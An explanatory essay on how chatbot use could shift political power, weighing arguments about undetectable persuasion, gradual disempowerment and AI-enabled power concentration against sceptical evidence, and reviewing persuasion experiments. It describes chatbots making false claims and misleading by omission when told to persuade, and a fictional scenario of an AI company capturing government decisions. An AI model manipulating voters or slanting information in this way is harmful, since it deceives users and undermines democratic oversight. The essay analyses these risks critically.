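# How wide use of AI could shift political power, and how societies would notice

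## What it means for AI use to shift political power

A language model is an AI system that a developer has trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Most people encounter one through a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which replies to questions they type. ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users in the autumn of 2026, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Wants ChatGPT To Be The App Store For AI*. Much of what they ask has nothing to do with politics, but some ask which party would bring down their rent, or who started a war. A reply can change what a person believes or how they vote, and if enough replies lean the same way, they could change who governs.

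### Three senses of political power

The most familiar form of political power is winning elections. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, describe democracy as a system in which the people hold political power and exercise it mainly by voting for representatives. Votes, seats and offices measure this kind of power. A chatbot can affect them by changing a voter's preference. It can also affect them without changing anyone's mind, for example by giving a wrong answer about who may vote in a primary, which can keep a candidate's supporter at home.

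Power also lies in what the public believes, for example about whether crime is rising, and in what it wants the government to do. Surveys measure both, often on a scale from 0 to 100. A one-point change on such a scale does not mean a one-percentage-point change in the vote, because someone whose warmth towards a party falls from 70 to 64 will probably still vote for it. Opinion also matters between elections, because politicians drop proposals that poll badly, and even governments that face no real election monitor it.

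Between states, power means that one government can get another to do something it would not otherwise have done. Evidence of this power includes treaty terms, votes in international bodies, and countries' decisions to join or decline sanctions. It is the hardest of the three to quantify, and it need not work through public opinion.

Public opinion, election results and relations between states can each change without the others changing. In a safe district, opinion can shift by several points and the same party still wins. A chatbot that discourages a few thousand people from voting can change the winner without changing anyone's opinion. A finding about attitudes is therefore not enough to draw conclusions about elections, let alone about relations between states.

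Summerfield and colleagues sort the effects of AI on democracy by what they act on. Epistemic effects are those on citizens' ability to make informed choices, and they include most of what a chatbot's answers could do to voters. Material effects are those on how elections are run. For instance, someone could use AI to overwhelm an election office, even if no voter consulted a chatbot. Foundational effects are slower and more diffuse. They include a loss of human accountability and a change in who holds wealth and power, and they could build up even if every election ran properly.

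### How a chatbot comes to give a political answer

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot which party has the better plan for housing. Several people and organisations have had a chance to shape the reply.

The earliest chance to influence a model comes with its training data, the text from which it learns. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The model learns to continue text much as its sources would. If most of those sources treat rent control as a failure, the model's replies will tend to do so as well. Developers select and filter this text, but other people wrote nearly all of it, so anyone who publishes a great deal where developers collect text, including a government, has some influence on the model.

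A model straight from that stage will continue a party manifesto as readily as a scientific abstract. Post-training, which shapes how a model answers and what it refuses, narrows the range of text it is likely to produce. In one common method, the model produces replies, a scoring process rewards those closest to what the developer wants, and similar replies become more likely. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, lists some of the traits the company rewards this way. One is answering so that nobody could identify the model as either conservative or liberal. This aim is moderate, but Anthropic chose it, and another company could choose a different one.

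Developers can also steer a chatbot through its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user writes anything. Anthropic reports that the system prompt can substantially change Claude's replies, though it does not guarantee the intended behaviour. An employee can change the prompt by editing text, without retraining the model, and conversations from then on begin with the new instructions. Businesses that build products on Claude can also configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy, so the same model can give a carefully balanced answer in one app and a less balanced one in another.

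Web search lets people outside the company influence a chatbot's answers. Training data stops at a cutoff date, so a model without search has no information about candidates who entered a race afterwards. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) presents search as the way to fill that gap. But with search, some system picks the pages the model draws on, and website owners compete to have theirs picked. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) leaves search out of its test of ChatGPT because finding and selecting sources involves separate systems. A chatbot could pass such a test and still give a one-sided answer about housing because the pages it retrieved were one-sided.

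The last factor is what the chatbot has stored about the user. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes memory features that keep a person's job, location, preferences and earlier conversations. A chatbot that has stored that the user is a landlord may open with a different part of the housing plan than it would for a tenant. Users can also set the tone and style of replies themselves. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) maintains that such settings change how ChatGPT communicates facts, not the facts themselves. That is a reasonable aim, but choosing which facts come first affects emphasis, which matters a great deal in politics.

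Metaxa and Engler point to further influences, including the filters that screen questions and replies and the way an interface displays its sources. The same question can also produce different replies by chance. A chatbot therefore rarely has a single answer to a political question, and slant means a consistent tilt across its range of answers towards one party, government or position.

Slant does not require a false statement. OpenAI distinguishes five forms of political bias:

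- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's viewpoint with charged language;
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own;
- covering one side of a question more fully than the other; and
- declining to answer without a good reason.

A reply could do any of these even if every fact in it were correct. There is also no agreed standard for an unslanted reply, and Anthropic concedes that there is no consensus on how to define or measure political bias. Anthropic aims for even-handedness between viewpoints, while OpenAI aims for objectivity, and these goals can conflict. If most supporters of one party believe something false, an even-handed reply would differ from an accurate one. Metaxa and Engler conclude that every developer is making a political choice, intentionally or not, and it is difficult to see how a developer could avoid one.

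### Four routes to a shift

Influence over a chatbot's answers can become political power in four ways. They differ in whether anyone intends the result and whether anyone has to change their mind.

Deliberate persuasion is the most obvious way AI use could shift political power. A campaign can instruct a chatbot to argue for its candidate, and a foreign government can do the same under a false name. This resembles canvassing, except that one operator can hold a great many conversations at once for little money. It still has ordinary limits, because people have to show up and keep talking, and the rival campaign can buy the same tool.

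An AI tool can favour one political side without anyone intending it to. Its training data may contain more from one side than the other, or a rule against offensive language may catch one side's vocabulary more often. Researchers use the term latent persuasion for the influence on opinion of a tool that nobody has told to persuade, such as a writing assistant whose suggested phrases happen to favour one position. People who use the assistant for help with an email have no particular reason to be on their guard, and opposing campaigns have no reason to respond because no campaign is involved.

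Control over a widely used AI system is a different kind of power, because it exists before anyone exercises it. A campaign has to pay for each person it reaches. The company that writes a popular chatbot's system prompt already has an audience and can change what much of it reads within a day. A government that regulates the company, or buys from it, may be able to press for such a change without altering the software itself. This power can exist even when the chatbot's answers are balanced, since balanced answers show only that nobody is using it now, or not in a way a test would detect.

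Dependence on an AI supplier can shift political power without any political messaging. If a country's ministries, hospitals and banks run on foreign models, the supplier or its government can raise the price or cut off the service. A country that expects this may give way on an unrelated dispute before anyone makes a threat. The supplier has less leverage if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its files, because it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Users may still need the supplier for the next version. This kind of dependence mainly shifts power between states, and a survey of citizens could miss it completely.

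In practice the routes overlap. A slant that began by accident becomes partly deliberate once the company learns of it and decides not to correct it.

### Individuals and totals

Through any of these routes, AI can change individuals without changing the total. Suppose that conversations with chatbots lead 8,000 people to switch from one party to another, and another 8,000 to switch the other way. Sixteen thousand people have changed their votes, which matters to them and perhaps to democracy, but the election result is the same as it would have been without the chatbots. An experiment on any one of those people could still have found a real effect.

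Political power can also shift when few people change their votes. If one voter in 200 switches, always in the same direction, hardly anyone will know someone who switched, but the result of a close election can still change. The direction of an influence can therefore matter more than its strength. Summerfield and colleagues similarly warn that even weak biases in widely used models could significantly change the distribution of political beliefs.

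Older sources of advice, such as thousands of local newspapers, teachers and relatives, all have biases, but the biases differ, so many of them cancel out across the public. When a large part of the public consults the same few AI systems, a bias in one of them reaches all its users at once. The size of this effect depends on how similar the answers are across users and across rival chatbots. Personalisation would work against a uniform bias, but a chatbot that agrees with everyone would move left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right. The public would then be more divided, even though its average view had not changed.

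### An election won by half a point

In a hypothetical election with a million voters, Rivera beats Cole by 502,500 votes to 497,500, a margin of half a percentage point. Before voting, 100,000 of the voters consulted the same chatbot. Did the chatbot decide the election?

The arithmetic allows it. A voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so each switch changes the gap by two. Rivera's lead of 5,000 would vanish if 2,500 of Rivera's voters had chosen Cole instead. That is 2.5% of the people who used the chatbot. In general, the net share of users who must switch to account for a lead is

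margin ÷ (2 × exposure),

where exposure is the share of voters who met the chatbot's answers. In this case it is 0.005 ÷ (2 × 0.1), or 0.025. If the chatbot instead brought out Rivera supporters who would otherwise have stayed at home, each of them adds only one vote to the gap, and the figure doubles to 5% of users.

So the chatbot could have decided the election. To know whether it did, we would need to know the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that directly, because each user voted only once, after the conversation. Comparing users with other voters does not solve the problem. Suppose that 56% of the chatbot's users voted for Rivera and only 49.6% of other voters did. If the users were younger than other voters, and young people preferred Rivera anyway, the same gap would appear even if the chatbot had not changed a single vote.

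It also matters what "without it" means. Without the chatbot, some users would have used a search engine or asked a relative, and if those sources would have moved them just as far towards Rivera, the chatbot made no difference to the result. The result can also be compared with what would have happened if people had used the same chatbot without its slant, and this comparison can lead to a different conclusion. If the chatbot described both housing plans accurately and 2,500 people found that they preferred Rivera's, the election would have gone differently without the chatbot, but there was no slant to remove. Many people would say that voters had become better informed.

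An investigator would also need to know what the chatbot told people, which is hard to reconstruct. Metaxa and Engler stress that chatbots change often, that many replies disappear when the user closes the page, and that researchers cannot find out what a chatbot would have answered last month to a question nobody recorded at the time. The investigator would also want to know whether any change of mind lasted until polling day, how many users moved towards Cole, and whether users passed on what they had read to people who never opened the chatbot, because the 2.5% is a net figure that already includes all these effects.

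Even a complete answer would leave it unclear what "decided" means. When the margin is half a point, heavy rain in one city or a candidate's poor performance in a television debate may also have moved 2,500 votes. If so, the result would have been different without any one of them, and each decided the election in the same sense as the chatbot did. It is more useful to ask how many votes the chatbot moved, on balance, and in which direction. This can be answered in principle, although a survey would need a very large sample to distinguish 2,500 votes in a million from none.

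## The argument that power could shift without anyone noticing

If a chatbot moved 2,500 votes in a million, even an investigator looking for the change would struggle to find it. Several writers on the risks of AI argue that a society could lose much more than one election without recognising it. Some expect this to happen through persuasion, and others as AI takes over work that governments and companies now need people to do.

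### Persuasion that people cannot see

Kokotajlo (2020) made an early version of the argument in *Persuasion Tools*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The post argued that AI could change which ideologies win well before anyone builds a general intelligence, meaning a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Persuading people does not require such a system. Campaigns already test their messages on focus groups, and recommendation software already selects much of the news that people read. Language models could add chatbots with millions of daily users, which an owner could retrain to convince them that a certain government is good. They could also add "coaches", which would study someone's past conversations and advise a user how to win that person over.

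Kokotajlo expected such tools to improve mainly because AI and large collections of data, which they depend on, were advancing rapidly. Faster feedback would also help. Earlier propagandists had only slow, unreliable signs of whether a message had worked, but software can analyze records of millions of conversations to find which approach works on which kind of person. Language models also make it easy to estimate a user's ideology, so a developer can train a system to change it. Even a modest gain, such as a 10% increase in how often people pass an idea on, would matter.

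These tools would help an ideology keep its followers and recruit new ones. The balance between ideologies might stay the same if all of them had equally good tools, but larger movements have more money and data, so Kokotajlo predicted fewer and stronger ideologies. A reader objected that the number might not fall, and that each ideology might instead become harder to leave. Kokotajlo conceded that this could be the better emphasis. In either case, the public would reason less well together and be slower to deal with other problems, including those that AI causes.

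The essay is cautious, although its subtitle mentions an AI takeover. Kokotajlo labelled it speculation, expected defences to improve alongside the tools, and thought public reasoning would probably get somewhat worse rather than collapse.

A later post on the same forum, *We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions* (trevor, 2023), made a much bolder claim. It argued that social media companies already run automated experiments on their users, and that governments have strong reasons to want the results. The software tries many combinations of posts, measures how each person responds, and shows more of whatever works. It can learn from signals that users do not know they are giving, such as how a finger speeds up and slows down while scrolling.

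According to trevor, people could not tell that they were being manipulated, for several reasons. The research needs huge numbers of unsuspecting users, so whoever runs it has to keep it secret. Users who realised what was happening would behave differently. The software could measure that too, so it would learn to avoid whatever alerts people as well as what persuades them. Many of the signals it relies on last only milliseconds. People also tend to think that manipulation works only on others, and they still judge the danger by the twentieth century, when most attempts failed.

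Platforms do use software of this kind to keep people scrolling, and trevor infers that they can also steer political beliefs, but gives no example of anyone doing so. The tasks differ because software can measure within seconds whether a post kept someone on the page, whereas a change in political loyalty may take months to show and has many other possible causes. Nor does trevor give a measurement to support the claim that manipulation becomes ten times more effective every four years. One reader replied that AI needs no new discoveries about the mind, because it could apply the familiar methods of demagogues to each person individually. That is easier to believe, though people would also recognise familiar methods more easily.

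### Institutions that stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start instead by asking why institutions serve people in the first place. The title is their term for a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over human roles.

Kulveit and colleagues think people keep institutions in line partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting, and partly by being needed. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, whatever the constitution requires. The researchers suspect that this need may matter more than elections do, and think it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

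Companies mostly make what people want because people have wages to spend. About 60% of US economic output goes to paying workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI systems did the work instead, less money would reach households, and companies would have less reason to make what they want.

Culture has depended on people too. Ideologies that ruined their communities tended to disappear with those communities. That limit on harmful ideologies would weaken if AI systems wrote, recommended and even consumed much of a society's culture.

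The state could come to rely on revenue from AI companies rather than from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. The state could also automate its security forces, whose human members can refuse an order.

A loss in one of these areas makes losses in the others more likely. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby against regulation and pay to shape public attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades. Attempts to repair the damage can also backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, nobody goes hungry, but the state no longer depends on citizens for money and they depend on it instead, so they have less to withhold in a dispute. All of this can happen without anyone planning it, as companies, ministries and individuals each adopt AI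 because it helps them, and those that hold back fall behind.

Whether the state needs people's labour may not matter so much. Governments in many democracies look after pensioners, who do little paid work, because pensioners vote. Norway has a large oil income and remains democratic. But pensioners live among workers whom the state does need, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil. It is therefore hard to know how long the vote alone would protect people whose labour nobody needed.

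Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned that people in general will lose influence to systems that nobody fully controls. In *Extreme power concentration* (2025), Rose Hadshar is more concerned that a small group will gain the influence that everyone else loses. Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, wrote the article for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. She expects power to become concentrated through some mixture of AI-assisted seizures of institutions, extreme wealth, and damage to the public's ability to understand what is happening.

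In the article's fictional scenario, a company called Apex AI holds three of the nine seats on a US government council that directs AI development, and it also supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with its rival Paradox, the council's economic models predict disaster and the proposal fails. Citizens ask their own AI advisers, most of which run on models from Apex or Paradox, and hear persuasive arguments that the merger serves the national interest.

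In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hadshar described how elections could continue in such a country. In this scenario, small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer the best state payments, and voters accept this arrangement because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment. Courts could continue in the same way. Hadshar asked how the US Supreme Court will analyse information in 10 or 20 years. If its staff rely on AI to sort and summarise the material, even entirely honest judges could depend on whoever built the system.

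### Why people might not notice

None of these authors sets out the claim about noticing as a formal argument, but four premises capture most of it:

1. The change is gradual, so power does not shift on any particular day.
2. Each step looks useful to the people who take it.
3. The AI systems that are gaining influence also supply much of the information that people use to judge them.
4. No group remains outside their influence, so people have nobody to compare themselves with.

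If all of these are true, people could live through a large loss of power and see only a series of improvements.

Individuals often miss gradual change, but societies can follow it when someone keeps records. Population ageing, for example, is common knowledge because statistical offices count births and deaths, and economists have followed labour's share of US output for more than a century. Political influence is harder to track. Kulveit and colleagues propose some measures, but point out that many institutions have no external standard for how well they serve people. Existing records could also be misleading. In a simplified model of automation they present, wages rise at first and collapse only later, before automation is complete, so someone who watched only wages would see good news until quite late.

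Change comes quickly in Hadshar's scenario, with unemployment rising and the US economy tripling within about six years. Everyone would notice changes on that scale, but people might well lose track of who was making the decisions.

AI often looks useful, for instance to a voter comparing two housing plans or a ministry that wants to answer letters faster, but less so to a translator who has lost work to it. People who lose out tend to complain, and they have unions and newspapers to help them, though growing prosperity might soften the complaints. Kulveit and colleagues draw a parallel with the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose artists now have better tools and a wider audience, but whose cultures remain marginal in the states where they live. The example illustrates well how a culture can flourish and still lack power, but it does not support the idea that people fail to notice,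 because Indigenous communities are well aware of their position.

Hadshar's scenario depends most on the premise about information, which holds there because two companies supply most of the AI and are about to merge. Where several companies compete, each has a reason to expose slant in the others' products, and so do journalists and foreign governments. Payrolls, tax receipts and vote counts also exist regardless of what a chatbot tells people about them.

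A slanted selection of sources is harder to catch than a false statement. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's essay, a reader imagined someone researching a topic through a search engine that picks pages to push them towards one conclusion. That person would trust the conclusion more because they believed they had reached it independently. Qureshi asked why people would not distrust what an AI system told them about the powerful. Hadshar answered that people have learned to trust much of what they read on the internet, and that information will arrive so fast that they will need AI to filter it. She added that severe distortion might do less harm than mild distortion, because it might lead people to stop using the systems.

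People who have never opened a chatbot are not necessarily an unexposed group, since they may still read articles that journalists wrote with one and vote for candidates whose staff consulted one. But exposure varies, so researchers can compare groups whose exposure differs. People in different countries use different chatbots and started at different times, and surveys from before late 2022 describe voters who had never used ChatGPT. Kulveit and colleagues themselves make a similar comparison between oil states and states funded by taxes. The groups in such comparisons also differ in other ways, which makes small effects hard to isolate, but a large effect could still show up.

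The premises make it believable that most people would miss a shift in power, but they do not show that everyone would. People who describe the shift in advance would presumably recognise it. More likely, some people would notice early, fail to prove it, and convince others too late. Kulveit and colleagues seem to have something like this in mind, because when they ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, they mostly discuss coordination. Any institution people might use to resist, such as the state, would be under pressure from the same companies.

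### Whether anything could count against the claim

Critics could object that no evidence could refute the claim that people would not notice a shift in power. Its defenders could cite any signs of a shift as support, and if researchers found none, they could say they had predicted that.

The objection is most damaging to trevor's post. Because the software is supposed to avoid detection, ten years without a scandal would fit the theory as well as ten years with several. Parts of the theory are testable in principle. Former employees could describe what a platform's experiments were for, or researchers could try and fail to change political views with the same kind of software. But the post names no finding that would count against its main claim.

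The other arguments can be tested, because a test can detect things that people don't notice. A chatbot's users might never notice its slant, but an audit, which puts controlled questions to an AI system and analyses its answers, could reveal it. Such an argument becomes untestable only if its defenders add that every possible test is compromised too. Hadshar's scenario comes close to this by 2035, when the executives control all the major channels of information. But much of what leads up to that point would be public, including the proposed merger and the source of the government's tax revenue.

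Hadshar is clearer than the other writers about what would change her mind. She told Qureshi that if AI stayed at its December 2025 level forever, she would worry about moderate concentration of power but not much about extreme concentration. Her article also lists developments that would keep power spread out. Automated AI research might not produce runaway progress, so slower companies could catch up. Competition might give ordinary consumers access to very capable models. AI might also make governments more transparent or help citizens take part directly in decisions.

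The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* depends on AI replacing most human labour and thinking. If institutions continue to need people, the loss of human power does not go far. Kulveit and colleagues do not name a result that would refute them once the replacement had happened, but their reasoning implies that it would be strong evidence against them if a state funded by AI revenue for decades still met its voters' costly demands.

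Kokotajlo made no dated predictions in the essay. A modest effect would fit the main forecast, whether or not better defences partly offset the effect. This caution makes the essay more believable but also difficult to prove wrong.

### The case for scepticism

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that people have exaggerated the threat from AI to elections. Campaigns have long spent heavily on mass persuasion, with poor results. Spending on the 2024 US election cycle exceeded $15 billion. Yet the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising and found an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Nine further experiments of their own also averaged zero. Another team showed about 1.7 million persuadable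 voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout.

Simon and Altay attribute these results to voters' existing loyalties, many of which formed early in life. They apply the same reasoning to people who become attached to a chatbot. Couples tend to share their politics, but mostly because people choose partners who already agree with them. If people seldom adopt the politics of someone they live with, it is unclear why a chatbot would be more persuasive.

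Voters' limited attention is another obstacle. AI makes messages cheaper to write, but voters already receive more than they can take in during a campaign. Most people who read false stories went looking for them, so producing more changes little. People are also less gullible than the warnings imply. Simon and Altay cite an analysis covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news and are more likely to doubt a true story than to believe a false one.

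Simon and Altay also review what happened in 2024, after commentators had predicted a "tech-enabled Armageddon". In India, researchers examined 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages and found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen. Britain's Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election. Meta reported that AI had generated less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during that year's elections. They see the alarm as the latest in a series of panics about new media, following earlier ones about radio and photo editing.

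They argue that if AI had swayed voters in large numbers, it would have left clearer traces, such as discrepancies in the polls. They accept that a company might slant its own chatbot for political reasons, but they expect all but the subtlest attempts to be discovered and provoke a backlash.

This is a strong case against large effects from AI-generated propaganda, but it applies less to chatbots that people choose to consult. The field experiments tested campaign messages, which voters can recognise as attempts to win them over. Someone who asks a chatbot about housing is already paying attention and has no opposing campaign to distrust. Simon and Altay respond that a wrong answer from a chatbot is much like a wrong statement from a friend, which people handle without changing their politics. But friends make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, whereas a single chatbot's slant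 pushes its users in the same direction. Simon and Altay acknowledge that conversations with language models have changed opinions in experiments, but note that the participants were paid to take part.

The evidence from 2024 has a similar limit. A count of viral fakes leaves out private conversations with chatbots, and few people were using chatbots for news at the time. An international survey in 2025 found that 7% did so. Simon and Altay themselves expect trust in language models to grow as the models become more accurate. Before the 2024 US election, Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics* warned against reading too much into past false alarms. Society probably overestimated the effect of online misinformation, but that does not show that AI will have no effect.

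Whether a shift would leave clear traces depends on its size. National polls often miss the result by a point or more, so a shift large enough to erase Rivera's half-point lead would not stand out. Simon and Altay concede that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtler ones. This is close to the view of Kokotajlo, who also expected the change to be small. They disagree about whether small effects would add up to something important, and neither essay contains an estimate that would settle this.

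Simon and Altay write about elections, mainly in democracies. Their work leaves the argument about institutions largely unaffected, because that argument does not require chatbots to change anyone's vote. Even after an election free of AI manipulation, the winner could have less to decide than before, because important decisions were now made by AI companies or by systems that ministers could not understand.

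Simon and Altay add that people may also perceive a shift that has not happened. In a study around the 2024 US presidential election, four out of five respondents worried about AI's role in election misinformation, and those who followed more news about AI worried more. If the loser of a close election blamed chatbots, many voters might believe the claim without evidence and stop trusting a result that AI had not changed.

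## Experiments in which chatbots argue for a candidate or policy

The field experiments that Simon and Altay rely on tested ordinary campaign contact and advertising, and found almost no effect on how people vote. Since 2024, researchers have also asked people to chat with a language model instructed to argue for one side. These conversations have had much larger effects, at least at first.

In a typical experiment, participants rate a candidate or policy, often on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person either to a chatbot that argues for one side or to a comparison group, which might chat about something non-political. Afterwards, everyone gives a rating again. Because assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike, and the difference between their average ratings after the conversations is the persuasion effect. An experiment can therefore supply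 the counterfactual that was missing from Rivera's election, but only for the people who took part and the conversations they had.

### Three national elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) reports experiments with voters during the 2024 US presidential campaign and the 2025 national campaigns in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The US experiment had more than 2,300 participants, according to an accompanying commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). These participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a model instructed to be respectful, keep to the facts and adapt its arguments to what the participant had said about their own politics.

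The conversations moved people towards the chatbot's candidate by an average of two or three points on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). The shift was largest among people who initially opposed that candidate, and it was larger when the chatbot discussed policies than when it discussed personality.

It is hard to tell from this how many votes would change. One referee of the manuscript, then titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, asked how many participants had switched. The published supplement gives a partial answer, because the researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. Participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris after talking with the pro-Harris chatbot than after talking with the pro-Trump one. The equivalent figure for Trump was 2.2 points.

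These figures compare two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, so they overstate the effect of either one alone. Support for Harris rose by 2.1 points after a conversation with the chatbot arguing for her, and support for Trump rose by 1.4 points after a conversation with the one arguing for him. If both campaigns had used such chatbots on similar numbers of voters, the effects would have mostly cancelled out.

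The chatbots also made their own candidate's supporters slightly more likely to say they would vote. Most participants had already put their chance of voting at 100%. Among the rest, Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot rated their chance of voting about four points higher than those who talked with the pro-Harris one. The equivalent difference among Harris supporters was about five points.

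The effects on vote choice were larger outside the United States. Canadians who heard the case for Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to choose him than those who heard the case for Pierre Poilievre, and the pro-Poilievre chatbot had an effect of 9.8 points. In Poland the effects were 9.5 points for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki, with wide margins of error. The US effects may have been smaller because Americans had unusually fixed opinions about Trump, who had dominated their politics for nearly a decade. A smaller US experiment fits this explanation. A chatbot discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, on which few people have a firm view, moved opinions by more than ten points on the 0–100 scale.

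In some conversations, Lin and colleagues told the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence. This cut the shift towards Poilievre from 7.2 points to 2.5, but made no clear difference for Carney or for either Polish candidate. Vargiu and Nai report that most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims in all three countries, even though all the chatbots had the same instructions to be truthful.

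### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied why some chatbots persuade better than others. They had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people about nine points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale of agreement.

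Larger models were modestly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added about 1.6 points. Post-training could matter more, since two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points.

For their own post-training, the researchers also trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about six points to nine, which matched a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Someone with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without any AI company's permission. The same method added less than one point, on average, to the effect of models that large companies had already refined.

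Giving the chatbot information about the participant made it only 0.4 points more persuasive on average. Depending on the method, the model received the person's opinion and their reasons for it, and sometimes also their age, gender and party. Kokotajlo and trevor both expected much of AI's persuasive power to come from learning what works on which kind of person. This result is evidence against that for a single conversation, but it doesn't show what a company could do with years of records about someone, which is the case trevor imagined.

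The chatbot's instructions mattered more than personal details. The researchers compared eight strategies, and the most effective was to give the participant a lot of facts and evidence. It produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from psychology did worse than that basic instruction. One was deep canvassing, in which canvassers listen without judgement and share personal stories. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

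The models that made the most claims also got a larger share of them wrong. Fact-checking software, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use information to argue and 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be false, compared with 16% for the average combination.

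The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. It looks as if people respond to the number of claims, and a model that has to produce many starts to run out of true ones. Accuracy scores can also miss part of the problem, because arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", according to David Rand, a senior author of both papers, quoted in The Good Men Project.

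A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), added evidence that quantity matters. It compared chatbots with people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000, but the chatbots still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The chatbots wrote 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the chatbots down and shortened their replies to match the debaters', the chatbots lost their advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching.

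Participants were also poor at noticing errors. Their impression of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

The finding about facts does not hold for every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave newer models the same instruction to argue with information. The instruction made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive, but it nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20 percentage points to 11. Without it, GPT-5 more often urged people to take action, such as calling a representative, and conversations with such appeals tended to produce larger shifts. The appeals may not have caused those shifts, because a chatbot may be more likely to suggest action to someone who already seems to agree.

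Researchers also disagree about whether a conversation is more persuasive than a single message. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive and tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

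### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Lin and colleagues concluded that their chatbots had larger effects than typical political advertisements. Seven months earlier, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had reached a different conclusion in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, based on two experiments with a total of 10,417 Americans.

In the first experiment, some participants talked with a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher made the same case, or a video on an unrelated subject. The chatbot raised support for immigrants' access to college aid by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the teacher's video raised it by 0.35. The second experiment replaced the teacher with real campaign advertisements of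 30 to 60 seconds, and added transgender rights and the minimum wage as issues. The chatbots again did no better, and the advertisements were slightly ahead on one of the two measures.

The disagreement is mainly about advertisements, because the chatbots performed similarly in both sets of policy experiments. A shift of 0.36 on a four-step scale equals about nine points out of 100, which is close to the average that Hackenburg and colleagues found in the UK. But Chen and colleagues compared their chatbots with unusually strong videos. They had picked the teacher's video because it had worked well in earlier research, and they told participants to pay careful attention. Lin and colleagues compared their chatbots with the very small effects that other researchers had measured for candidate advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le criticise that comparison in their 2026 paper because the earlier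 experiments had different participants and settings.

It is also easier to change someone's mind about tuition fees than about Donald Trump, whether with a video or a chatbot. A fair comparison of videos and chatbots therefore has to have both argue for the same position in the same experiment.

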